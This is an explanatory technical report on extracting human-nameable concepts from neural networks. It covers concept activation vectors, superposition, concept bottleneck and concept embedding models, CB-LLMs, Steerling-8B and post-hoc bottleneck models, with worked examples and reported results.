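# Extracting discrete concepts from a neural network's encoder with concept bottlenecks, clustering and gradients

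## Encoders, activations and the two ways to get concepts

Concept extraction is a family of interpretability methods, used to study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network that sorts photographs or continues a sentence stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, which people cannot read directly. These methods translate the lists into a finite set of properties that people can recognise and name, such as "striped", "hooked beak" or "place name". Researchers use the translation to explain predictions and to find biases a network has learned from its training data. In some designs, a user can also correct a wrong concept by hand and get a new answer.

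Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, described an interpretation as a function from a space whose axes are the network's own quantities (pixels, neurons) to one whose axes are human concepts. They expected that the function might fail on some inputs and would never cover every concept people have.

### From input to activation to concept scores

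Each layer of a neural network takes the numbers from the layer before, combines them using learned weights and passes on a new list. When a researcher picks a layer to study, the network up to and including that layer is the encoder, and the list of numbers the layer outputs is the activation. Each position in the list is one neuron. The same photograph has a different activation at every layer. The activation also depends on which part of the input is studied. An image network often keeps a separate vector for each patch of the picture, and the researcher can study the patches one by one or join them into one long vector. A language model has one activation per token (a word or a piece of a word).

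The encoder g turns an input x into an activation z = g(x). A second function h, the concept projection, turns the activation into concept scores c = h(z), one number per concept. A predictor f then turns the scores into an answer y = f(c). *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses this notation. In its example, a photograph of a room has a brightness score of 0.6 and an "indoor" score of 0.8, which contribute to the answer "living room".

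The last step, y = f(c), is literally true only of a concept bottleneck model, which must compute its answer from the concept scores alone. In an ordinary network, the remaining layers compute the answer from z, and the researcher computes the concept scores separately. Those scores may be accurate even if the concepts they measure don't affect the answer.

Papers define "concept" differently. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) identifies four uses of the word: attributes that people define, clusters of similar samples, typical examples, and phrases from a written description of a class. In this report, a concept is a property that people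 can recognise and name. A concept unit is a cluster, direction or bottleneck output in the extracted set that is meant to stand for a concept. The terms are separate because a unit can exist without anybody knowing which concept, if any, it stands for.

### Why single neurons mix several things

The simplest concept projection would treat each neuron as one concept, and sometimes this works. Poeta and colleagues describe Network Dissection, a method that compares where a neuron is active in an image with regions that people have labelled. It found individual neurons that matched recognisable objects. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

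*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several causes of a neuron responding to more than one property. One is that the directions storing the properties may not line up with the neurons' axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two properties as two directions at right angles. If the directions lie along the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to one property. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties, but no information is lost, because rotating the directions back restores the original arrangement.

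Another cause is that a network may have to represent far more properties than a layer has neurons. A layer with a thousand neurons has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, so representing more properties than that makes their directions overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored it as an explanation of polysemantic neurons. In the simplest case, one neuron represents two properties, with an output of +1 for property A and −1 for property B, and its sign shows which is present. If both occur together, they cancel and its output is zero, the same as when neither is present. If each property occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur together in only one out of ten thousand, so rare properties can share a neuron with few errors.

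Neurons can also mix properties by accident. Shi and colleagues report that in small models with neurons to spare, random starting weights may put several properties on the same neuron, and training can leave them there. So a polysemantic neuron does not show by itself that a layer is overcrowded. The remedy also depends on the cause, since a better choice of axes is enough to undo a rotation, while crowding requires more directions than there are neurons.

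We may learn little about a network even from a neuron with a clear meaning. Shi and colleagues cite experiments on neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

### Concept directions

If individual axes don't correspond to concepts, other directions might. A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which a concept becomes stronger. This idea assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly the property it represents is present in the input.

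Kim and colleagues gave the standard recipe for finding a concept's direction. For "striped", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the encoder and keeps the activations z at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier, which has weights v and an offset b, so that v · z + b is positive for the striped pictures and negative for the others. The product v · z multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the results. The vector v, called the concept activation vector (CAV), is at right angles to the flat boundary between the two groups and points towards the striped side. For a new picture, v · z + b is the concept score. The recipe needs few examples, and Kim and colleagues worked with sets as small as 30 images from a search engine.

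A faster variant skips the classifier and subtracts the mean activation of the random pictures from that of the striped ones. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) cites an average speed-up of 46 times. In both versions, the direction depends partly on the comparison set. For example, comparing "brown hair" with "black hair" instead of random pictures gives a different vector, which isolates the colour.

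Kim and colleagues warned that any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even two random sets. Activations usually have many more dimensions than the researcher has examples, so a flat surface can nearly always separate the training examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested 148 concepts on a common image network and found every one perfectly separable on the training pictures. Only accuracy on new pictures is informative, and even that shows just that the concept can be read from z. Shi and colleagues note that many properties can be read this way even from networks with random, untrained weights.

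Poor separation is also ambiguous. The network may have learned the concept in a form that a linear reading misses, although *FastCAV* (2025) follows the usual interpretation that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept at that layer. When one neuron encodes two properties, the best linear reading recovers only half of the variation in each, however rare the two are, while a reading that treats positive and negative values separately recovers nearly all of it. Some concepts may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues describe language models that arrange days and months in a circle, although researchers dispute whether the circle is one feature or several overlapping ones.

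### Three senses of "discrete"

Papers describe extracted concepts as discrete and mean different things by it.

Researchers sometimes make a concept either on or off by setting a threshold, for instance c = 1 if v · z + b > 0 and c = 0 otherwise. Any number of concepts can be on for the same input. Most concept bottleneck models keep a graded score instead, usually between 0 and 1. Knab and colleagues point out that a score of zero is ambiguous, because it can mean weak evidence, evidence that the concept is absent, or no information either way.

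Sometimes "discrete" means that each activation belongs to exactly one cluster. An algorithm sorts the activations into K groups and records only which group each one belongs to, typically the group whose centroid (the mean of its activations) is nearest. A patch showing a striped green wing must go in the stripe group or the green group, or in a separate group for striped green patches if there are enough of them.

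Sometimes only the list of concepts is discrete. The researcher has a dictionary, which is a finite list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of them, z ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …. The weights vary continuously, and several can be nonzero at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary and keeps most of the weights at zero.

A photograph of a zebra on grass could be described using units for "striped", "grass" and "water". An on/off description might be (1, 1, 0), a cluster description just "striped", and a dictionary description (2.1, 0.7, 0). For clusters and dictionaries, the researcher chooses the number of units, so it is not a count of the concepts the network has learned. Shi and colleagues mention a 34-million-entry dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million entries were ever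 active.

### Choosing the names first

Knab and colleagues distinguish two workflows by the order of their steps. In the workflow they call top-down, someone first decides which concepts matter and then trains the system to detect them. The list of concepts may come from domain experts or, increasingly, from a language model prompted for useful attributes.

Detecting a concept requires labelled examples with and without it. When the data has no labels, researchers often use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which places pictures and text in a common space, and score each picture by its closeness to a phrase such as "hooked beak". This saves work, but the accuracy of the labels then depends on how well CLIP recognizes hooked beaks. Computing a concept activation vector requires only a trained network's activations and the user's examples, while building concepts into the network requires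 permission to train it.

Training a network to predict concepts may make them easier to detect. Poeta and colleagues report a comparison on bird photographs in which linear classifiers on an ordinary network's activations detected the concepts with 91% accuracy, against 97% for a network trained to predict them. The ordinary network had evidently learned many of the concepts, though not all, without being trained to predict them.

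The main weakness of a concept list drawn up in advance is that it may be incomplete. If the task depends on something not on the list, a bottleneck either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in the scores of other concepts, a fault known as leakage. A detector can also rely on the wrong cue, as in Knab and colleagues' example of a model that recognises "outdoors" by the grass. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that a researcher who has trained a classifier for "horse" tends to believe that it found horses, and rarely inspects it as closely as a unit that had no label to begin with.

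### Finding the patterns first

In the bottom-up workflow, the researcher collects activations from a large body of data, uses an algorithm to find recurring groups or directions, and only then identifies the concepts they represent. For example, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations without labels. It names each direction by matching it to the text embeddings of a large vocabulary, then trains a concept bottleneck model on the named directions.

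This workflow does not need concept labels, but it does need plenty of data, direct access to activations and a way to name the discovered units. Much of the work is naming them. There are often hundreds or thousands of units, more than anyone will inspect carefully, and the algorithm does not guarantee that a unit matches a property people have a word for. A unit may cover only part of a concept, or two concepts at once.

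Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the choice should depend on whether the user already knows the concept. They cite an evaluation on 113 text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers using a sparse autoencoder's units did no better than classifiers using the original activations. This is unsurprising because the autoencoder only approximates the activation and cannot add information to it. But training a classifier requires a concept chosen in advance, which doesn't help someone who wants to know which properties of a headline predict clicks and has no list of candidates. The argument is persuasive as a rule of thumb, though Peng and colleagues also mention newer results in which sparse autoencoders are competitive on known concepts.

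### What the evidence has to settle

Whichever order a researcher follows, the usefulness of the resulting set depends on whether repeating the work produces the same concepts and whether each unit represents the concept it is named after.

Whether repeating the method gives the same concept vector depends on what changes between repetitions. Wenkmann and Garreau studied the random pictures used to compute concept activation vectors. Different random pictures give different vectors, but the variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using more of them makes the vectors more stable. Changing the source of the concept examples affects the vectors more. Poeta and colleagues report a comparison of vectors for the same concept from different datasets, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average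 was below 0.1, with 0.27 for "ceiling" and 0.01 for "bag". Sampling noise may explain part of the difference, but it is hard to regard vectors this dissimilar as representing the same concept.

To address the second question, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a classifier for a concept such as "horse", collected pictures without horses that it wrongly accepted, and trained a new classifier with those pictures as its positive examples. Tested on real examples across the 148 concepts, the new classifiers averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two sets of directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. Some similarity is expected because the first classifier chose the second one's examples, but the accuracy shows that a classifier can perform well above chance by relying on things that merely accompany the concept.

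Whether a concept is stable and whether it is correctly named are separate questions. If a "horse" direction actually tracks fences and riders, it will reappear in every new batch of horse photographs that contains them, even though its name is wrong.

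## Training a network with a concept bottleneck

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which base their answers only on named concepts, existed for image classification by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) with a simple change to an ordinary network. They resized one layer to have one neuron per concept, and penalised each neuron when its output differed from its concept's label.

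### Two losses and three ways to train

Each training example consists of an input x, its concept labels c and the correct answer y. The network computes concept scores ĉ = h(g(x)) and then an answer f(ĉ). Training adjusts the weights to reduce two kinds of error.

The concept loss L_C measures how far the scores are from the labels. For a concept that is present or absent, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which equals −log ĉ if the concept is present and −log(1 − ĉ) if it is absent. For a photograph without a bed, a "bed" score of 0.8 gives a loss of 1.61, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11. L_C is the sum of these values over all the concepts. The task loss L_Y compares the final answer with y. When the answer or the concepts are graded, like the severity of a disease, the squared difference can replace cross-entropy.

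Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses. In the formulas below, the sums run over the training examples.

Independent training fits the two halves of the model separately. The predictor f learns from the true concept labels and never sees a predicted score:

minimise Σ L_C(h(g(x)), c) over g and h, and Σ L_Y(f(c), y) over f.

Sequential training fits g and h in the same way, then freezes them and trains the predictor on the scores they produce:

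minimise Σ L_C(h(g(x)), c) over g and h, then Σ L_Y(f(ĉ), y) over f.

Joint training fits everything at once:

minimise Σ [L_Y(f(h(g(x))), y) + λ L_C(h(g(x)), c)] over g, h and f.

In joint training, the number λ sets how much the concept labels matter. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the labels. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

Unlike an independently trained predictor, a sequentially trained one can learn which scores are unreliable and give them less weight. Joint training also lets the task loss change the scores. This can make the answers more accurate, but it encourages leakage, because a score that carries extra information about the answer lowers the task loss.

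### Knee X-rays and bird photographs

Koh and colleagues tested the three procedures on two datasets. The first had 36,369 knee X-rays, which the models graded for arthritis on a four-level scale. Radiologists use its ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, when they assign the grade. The second had 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 concepts for wing colour, beak shape and similar attributes.

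| Training | X-ray error (scale 0–3) | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% |

The X-ray errors are root mean square errors. The bottleneck did not increase the error on X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck raised the error by two to seven percentage points. As with the bird concepts, the bottleneck models predicted the X-ray concepts better than linear classifiers on an ordinary network did, with an average error of 0.53 compared with 0.68.

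It may seem odd that forcing a network through ten numbers can improve its answers. Koh and colleagues sketched an explanation for a simple case, in which the concepts are a noisy linear function of d input values and the answer is a noisy linear function of k concepts. With many training examples, the extra error that an independent bottleneck makes from having limited data, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

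((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the answer and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is 0.1. A few clean concepts thus make learning much easier, provided that the answer really does depend on the input only through them.

The concepts also helped when a misleading cue from training no longer predicted the species. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's test accuracy was 37%, while the bottleneck models reached 50% to 52%. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wing" appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the background predicted the concept less well than it predicted the species. Koh and colleagues did not expect every set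 of concepts to help in this way.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Because the answer depends only on the concept scores, a user who spots a wrong score can replace it and recompute the answer. This is an intervention. Suppose a model decides whether a photograph shows a living room or a bedroom. It gives "bed" a score of 0.8, "sofa" 0.6 and "TV" 0.9, and its linear predictor has weights of −3, 1 and 1, where positive values favour "living room". The weighted sum, or logit, is

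−3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9 = −0.9.

The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts this logit into a probability of 0.29 for "living room", so the model answers "bedroom". The user sees that the "bed" is a long bench and sets its score to 0. This raises the logit to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82, so the answer changes to "living room". Because the predictor is linear, the user can calculate the change in the logit beforehand by multiplying the weight by the change in the score: −3 × (0 − 0.8) = 2.4.

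Koh and colleagues simulated such a user by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. On X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several of these groups to get a large gain. The independent model was the most accurate once they had replaced all the concepts, as expected, since its predictor had learned from true values.

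Good concept predictions did not guarantee useful interventions. On X-rays, a joint model with λ reduced to 0.01 made slightly larger errors after intervention than before. Its concept scores had come to differ from the true concept values, so the true values were unlike the inputs its predictor had been trained on. Interventions also helped less with a linear predictor than with a small three-layer network, although the two were about equally accurate before intervention. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

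Unlike real users, the simulated users also never made mistakes, and on the bird data they had information that the photograph did not show. Because the original labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues had used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept values. A corrected wing colour therefore described the species rather than the individual bird, so each correction revealed something about the species the network had to predict. Koh and colleagues did skip concepts that were not visible in the picture, but described the results as optimistic.

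An intervention changes only the model's score for a concept, so it doesn't show that the concept causes the outcome being predicted. In an example from Koh and colleagues, correcting a knee's "swelling" score might improve the predicted arthritis grade because swelling and arthritis tend to occur together, even if causing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis.

### What a missing concept costs

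The bird dataset has an unusually thorough list of concepts. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the list is too short. In one test, they used eight yes/no attributes of celebrity photographs to define 256 classes, but gave the models concept labels for only six. Six on/off scores have 64 possible combinations, so a model that uses nothing else can distinguish at most 64 of the 256 classes. If the classes were equally common, its accuracy could not exceed 25%, however well it recognised the six concepts.

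The simplest remedy is a hybrid bottleneck, which adds neurons without concept labels next to the labelled ones. The extra neurons can carry information that the concept list leaves out, and accuracy recovers. But the predictor can then get most of the information it needs from the extra neurons. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting a hybrid model's concepts had little effect on its accuracy.

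Their own design, the concept embedding model, attaches the extra capacity to the concepts themselves. For each concept the network computes two vectors, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent, together with a probability p that it is present. The bottleneck receives the mixture

p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

In the image experiments each vector had 16 numbers, so the predictor received 16 per concept instead of one. If the model wrongly scores a concept at p = 0.1, a user can correct it by setting p to 1, which replaces a mixture that was nine-tenths c⁻ with c⁺. During training, the true label replaces p at random a quarter of the time, so that the predictor learns to handle corrections.

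Concept embedding models were more accurate than CBMs with a single number per concept, by up to 45% on a synthetic task designed to favour vectors. On the celebrity photographs, they beat even an ordinary network without concepts by 5%. They also responded well to interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained models on a quarter of the bird concepts and used the bottlenecks to predict the other three quarters. The concept embedding model's predictions were 94.3% accurate, and the hybrid's were 91.8% accurate.

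It is less clear that the gain comes from the concepts themselves. Both vectors are computed from the whole image, and nothing restricts them to information about their own concept. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "has white wings", birds with and without white wings formed separate groups, but within each group birds of the same species lay close together. They regarded this as a useful hierarchy, but it also means that the wing-colour vector contains information about the species, which a user who looks only at p does not see.

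### Graded, on/off and probabilistic scores

A bottleneck with one number per concept can pass on a continuous score or round it to on or off, usually at a threshold of 0.5. A third option, the probabilistic reading, treats a "bed" score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that there is a bed, works out the answer for every combination of concepts and averages the answers according to how likely each combination is. Here are the three applied to the living-room example, with the concepts treated as independent in the last row:

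| Scores | "Living room" before correction | After setting "bed" to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| On/off | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Continuous | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Probabilistic | 0.32 | 0.80 |

The results are similar here, but on/off scores can change the output sharply near the threshold. If the "bed" score drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the probability jumps from 0.27 to 0.88 with on/off scores, but only rises from 0.49 to 0.51 with continuous ones. The probabilistic version also changes smoothly, and unlike a continuous score, it distinguishes "probably a bed" from "a small part of a bed". But the number of combinations doubles with each added concept, so a model with many concepts needs a shortcut.

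Rounding can also discard information needed for the task. In one of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' synthetic tasks, each concept records whether a hidden number is positive, and the model must predict whether two of those numbers add up to more than zero. If both numbers have the same sign, the on/off concepts determine the answer. If the signs differ, as they do half the time, the model can only guess, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%. A graded score that rises with the hidden number can improve accuracy, but then it conveys more than the concept's name suggests.

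The same trade-off appears with real images. In Koh and colleagues' joint bird model, the predictor received logits, which can take any value. When they passed it probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.6%, but interventions worked better. *Chat-CBM* (2025) describes a dataset on which standard CBMs are accurate but correcting their concepts doesn't help, and attributes this to leakage. Its own model, which uses a language model to make the final prediction, was more accurate on that dataset than an on/off CBM and responded to corrections. On/off or probability scores therefore seem safer for a user who mainly wants to correct the model, though they reduce accuracy somewhat.

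The labels can be uncertain as well as the scores, particularly when a language model wrote them. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) estimates how uncertain each of these labels is and takes this into account in training.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Text classifiers can have a bottleneck too, but asking a language model about each of 476 concepts in each of 560,000 texts would take more than 266 million queries. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, avoided this by asking ChatGPT only for a list of concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. They then used a smaller model to turn every text and every concept into a vector, and labelled each text with the similarity between its vector and each concept's vector. They trained a bottleneck on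 these labels and a linear predictor on the bottleneck, with a penalty that kept most of the predictor's weights at or near zero.

On four datasets the resulting models, called CB-LLMs, reached accuracies of 94% to 99%, within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model. Accuracy was 0.9 to 5 points lower without a correction step that set a concept's label to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the text. The correction removes some mistakes from the concept labels, but it also makes them depend on the class the model is trained to predict. A positive review that complains about the bill gets a zero for "overpriced", so the unit learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". Some of the gain in accuracy may come from this dependence.

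The "overpriced" unit largely tracked price. When Sun and colleagues switched it off, the predicted sentiment of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as describing something as overpriced.

Generating text is harder than classifying it, because no list of concepts contains everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore used a hybrid bottleneck for generation, with an unlabelled layer beside the concept units. To keep this layer from encoding the concepts itself, they trained a classifier to predict the concepts from it while training the layer to make that classifier fail.

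They then tested whether the concept units controlled the output. They set one unit, such as "sport", to a high value and the others to zero, generated text with the model, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text was about sport. On a dataset with 14 topics, the text matched the chosen topic 76% of the time with adversarial training and 21% of the time without it. The concept units recognised the topic of a given text with 99% accuracy in both versions, so accurate detection did not ensure control over the output.

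The topics in that experiment were the dataset's class labels. *Concept Layers* (2025) objects that CB-LLMs depend on another language model for their concepts and are tied to a single task. A general-purpose model would need a far larger list of concepts, as well as labels for its whole training corpus.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B (2026), an attempt to build such a model with a concept bottleneck. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, with the bottleneck in place from the start. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked words and writes text in blocks instead of one token at a time.

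Its concept labels come from other language models. Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model described each passage with free-form tags. After removing duplicates, Guide Labs sorted the remaining 14 million tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and clusters with nearly the same meaning were merged. Adding a few labels for tone and similar properties brought the total to 33,732 concepts. A smaller model trained on these examples then labelled the whole training corpus.

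The labels are usable but noisy. A language model rated their relevance to new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. In a study of 34 concepts, people saw words typical of each concept's passages and rated how well different names fit. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

Inside the model, the bottleneck sits between the last layer and the output. It splits the activation z into three parts:

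z = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of directions for the 33,732 named concepts, which Guide Labs calls known concepts. The second, û, is a weighted sum of directions for 101,196 unnamed "unknown" concepts that the model learns in training. The residual, ε, is what remains. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token.

The path from this sum to the output is linear. Each possible next token y has a vector W_y, and its logit is

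k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y.

A single concept with weight k_i and direction K_i adds k_i (K_i · W_y) to the logit of token y. If the weight is 0.5 and K_i · W_y is 4, the concept adds 2. This contribution is exact, but the formula doesn't show how the earlier layers computed the weight.

Labels are given for whole passages, not for the words that express a concept. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the passage, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − k_t) over all tokens t, where k_t is the concept's score at token t. A second loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones leave out, and a third discourages the two sets from carrying the same information. Early in training, the true labels replace the predicted concepts, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. The model then gradually switches to its own predictions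 and uses only those by the end of training.

To test whether the concept module makes a model worse as it grows, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the module and fitted curves to their losses. Loss fell slightly faster with computing power in the models that had the module. Guide Labs attributes this partly to a handicap in small models, since the same concept list takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. Measures of interpretability also improved with scale, including how well each concept's direction matched words related to its name.

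These results make a steeply growing penalty unlikely, but they do not measure the penalty at the full 8 billion parameters. The largest of the small concept models used about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's computing power. Steerling-8B itself was compared with other developers' older models, which had different training data and 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B at 48.2% but behind LLaMA3 8B at 60.0%.

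### Whether the concepts drive the output

A model trained on concept labels can look interpretable even when the concepts contribute little to its predictions. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised similar doubts soon after the first CBMs. It used gradients to trace concept scores back to pixels in the same X-ray and bird images, and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. If a model also has an unlabelled path to the output, its predictor may bypass the concepts, as the CB-LLM with 99% concept accuracy and 21% control illustrates.

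Steerling-8B has two such paths, the unknown concepts and the residual. Guide Labs recognises the risk that the residual could carry most of the prediction, which would leave the breakdown exact but uninformative. The residual is defined as z − k̂ − û, so the three parts add up to z for any concept directions, even random ones.

Guide Labs' first reply is that training works against this outcome. Besides using the losses already described, the developers randomly dropped the residual during training so that the model could not depend on it. They kept the residual in the design after testing a model with about 1.5 billion parameters without it. Every prediction in that model had to pass through known or unknown concepts, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, fell from about 36% to 31%.

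Their second reply is to measure what share of a token's logit comes from concepts, using the absolute sizes of the logit's three contributions. For the finished model the share is 87.6%. But this figure includes the unknown concepts, which outnumber the known ones three to one, so it doesn't measure how much of the prediction a person could explain by name. The share can also be misleading because contributions with opposite signs cancel in the logit but not in the sum of absolute sizes. If the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or 91%, although the residual alone would give the same final logit of 1.

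Steering provides more direct evidence about the named concepts. Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the model's activations and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept. Over 72 concepts, steered text averaged 1.07 after the main training run, compared with 0.03 without steering and 0.91 when the developers instead put the concept's name and description in the prompt. But the steered text was much less fluent than the prompted text, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength the developers tried. They then trained the model to respond to added directions, and the average rose to 1.25.

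This shows that many of the named directions can influence what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that they normally do, because the model was trained to respond to directions added from outside. A stronger test would remove the known concepts' contribution from ordinary predictions, leave the unknown concepts and the residual unchanged, and measure how much worse the predictions become.

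## Adding a bottleneck to an encoder that is already trained

Steerling-8B had its bottleneck from the start of training. Many users already have a trained network and cannot afford to retrain it. They can instead build a post-hoc concept bottleneck model by leaving the encoder unchanged, fitting a concept projection to its activations, and fitting a new predictor to the concept scores.

The model is still y = f(h(g(x))), but the encoder g is frozen, so its weights no longer change. The projection h is usually a single matrix, so each concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The predictor f is also linear. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of labels for fitting h: a separate dataset labelled by people, and another model that labels the task's own images. They also warn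 that a post-hoc bottleneck model can be accurate even when its concepts are not faithful.

Koh and colleagues pointed out that a linear classifier attached to a finished network may predict a concept well but gives the user no clear way to change the network's representation of that concept alone. In a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (CBM), by contrast, the answer depends on the concept scores, so a user can intervene on them. But the post-hoc CBM is a new model, so its answers may differ from the original network's, and its weights explain only its own answers.

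Three of the main methods differ in where the concept labels come from, but they fit the predictor in nearly the same way:

minimise Σ L_Y(f(ĉ), y) + λ [α Σ |w| + (1 − α) Σ w²] over f.

Here ĉ = h(g(x)), and w runs over the predictor's weights. The first penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, because it falls by the same amount when a weight shrinks from 0.1 to 0 as when one shrinks from 1.1 to 1. The second penalty falls by only 0.01 in the first case and by 0.21 in the second, so small weights tend to stay nonzero. With α at 0.99, a common choice, the first penalty dominates, and each class depends on relatively few concepts.

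### Concept directions from a separate dataset

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the projection from concept activation vectors. For each concept they used 50 pictures that show it and 50 that don't. If v is the resulting vector, the concept score of a new activation z is

ĉ = (v · z) / (v · v).

If z is (3, 1) and v is (1, 1), the score is 4/2 = 2. The directions stay fixed once they are all set, and only the predictor learns from the task's data.

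The pictures used to define the concepts can come from a different dataset than the task's pictures. For a skin lesion classifier, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight concepts, including the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists associate with melanoma, from a separate dermatology dataset. They trained every model on a single graphics card.

| Task | Original network | Post-hoc CBM | With residual path |
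|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Birds (200 species) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The skin lesion figures are the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues called the post-hoc CBM comparable to the original model on everything except CIFAR-100. That seems generous for ISIC and for CIFAR-10, where it lost 11 percentage points. Still, it is striking that eight concepts are nearly enough to match the original on HAM10000.

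The method needs far fewer labels. On the birds, an ordinary CBM with the same frozen encoder reached 62.9%, but only with labels for all 112 concepts on every training picture. To match the post-hoc model, it needed about 20 times as many labels.

When the encoder is CLIP's image encoder, the 100 pictures per concept are unnecessary, because the vector that CLIP computes for the word "stripes" can serve as v. With 527 concepts obtained this way instead of 170 labelled ones, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 52% to 60%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, so directions learned from labelled pictures are better in a field like dermatology, where labelled examples already exist and experts agree on a short list of concepts.

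### A residual path around the bottleneck

The last column of the table comes from a hybrid, in which a second linear predictor r reads the activation directly. It learns last, with the projection and the first predictor fixed:

minimise Σ L_Y(f(ĉ) + r(z), y) over r.

So r is fitted to what the concepts leave unexplained, but this order of training doesn't limit how much r contributes. Suppose the concepts give a photograph a logit of 2 for "rose" and 1 for "tulip", and r adds 0 and 1.5. The model answers "tulip", although the concepts favour "rose". On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that adding r mostly changed answers the concept-only model was unsure of, and most of those answers had been wrong. They acknowledged that r may dominate when the concept list is poor.

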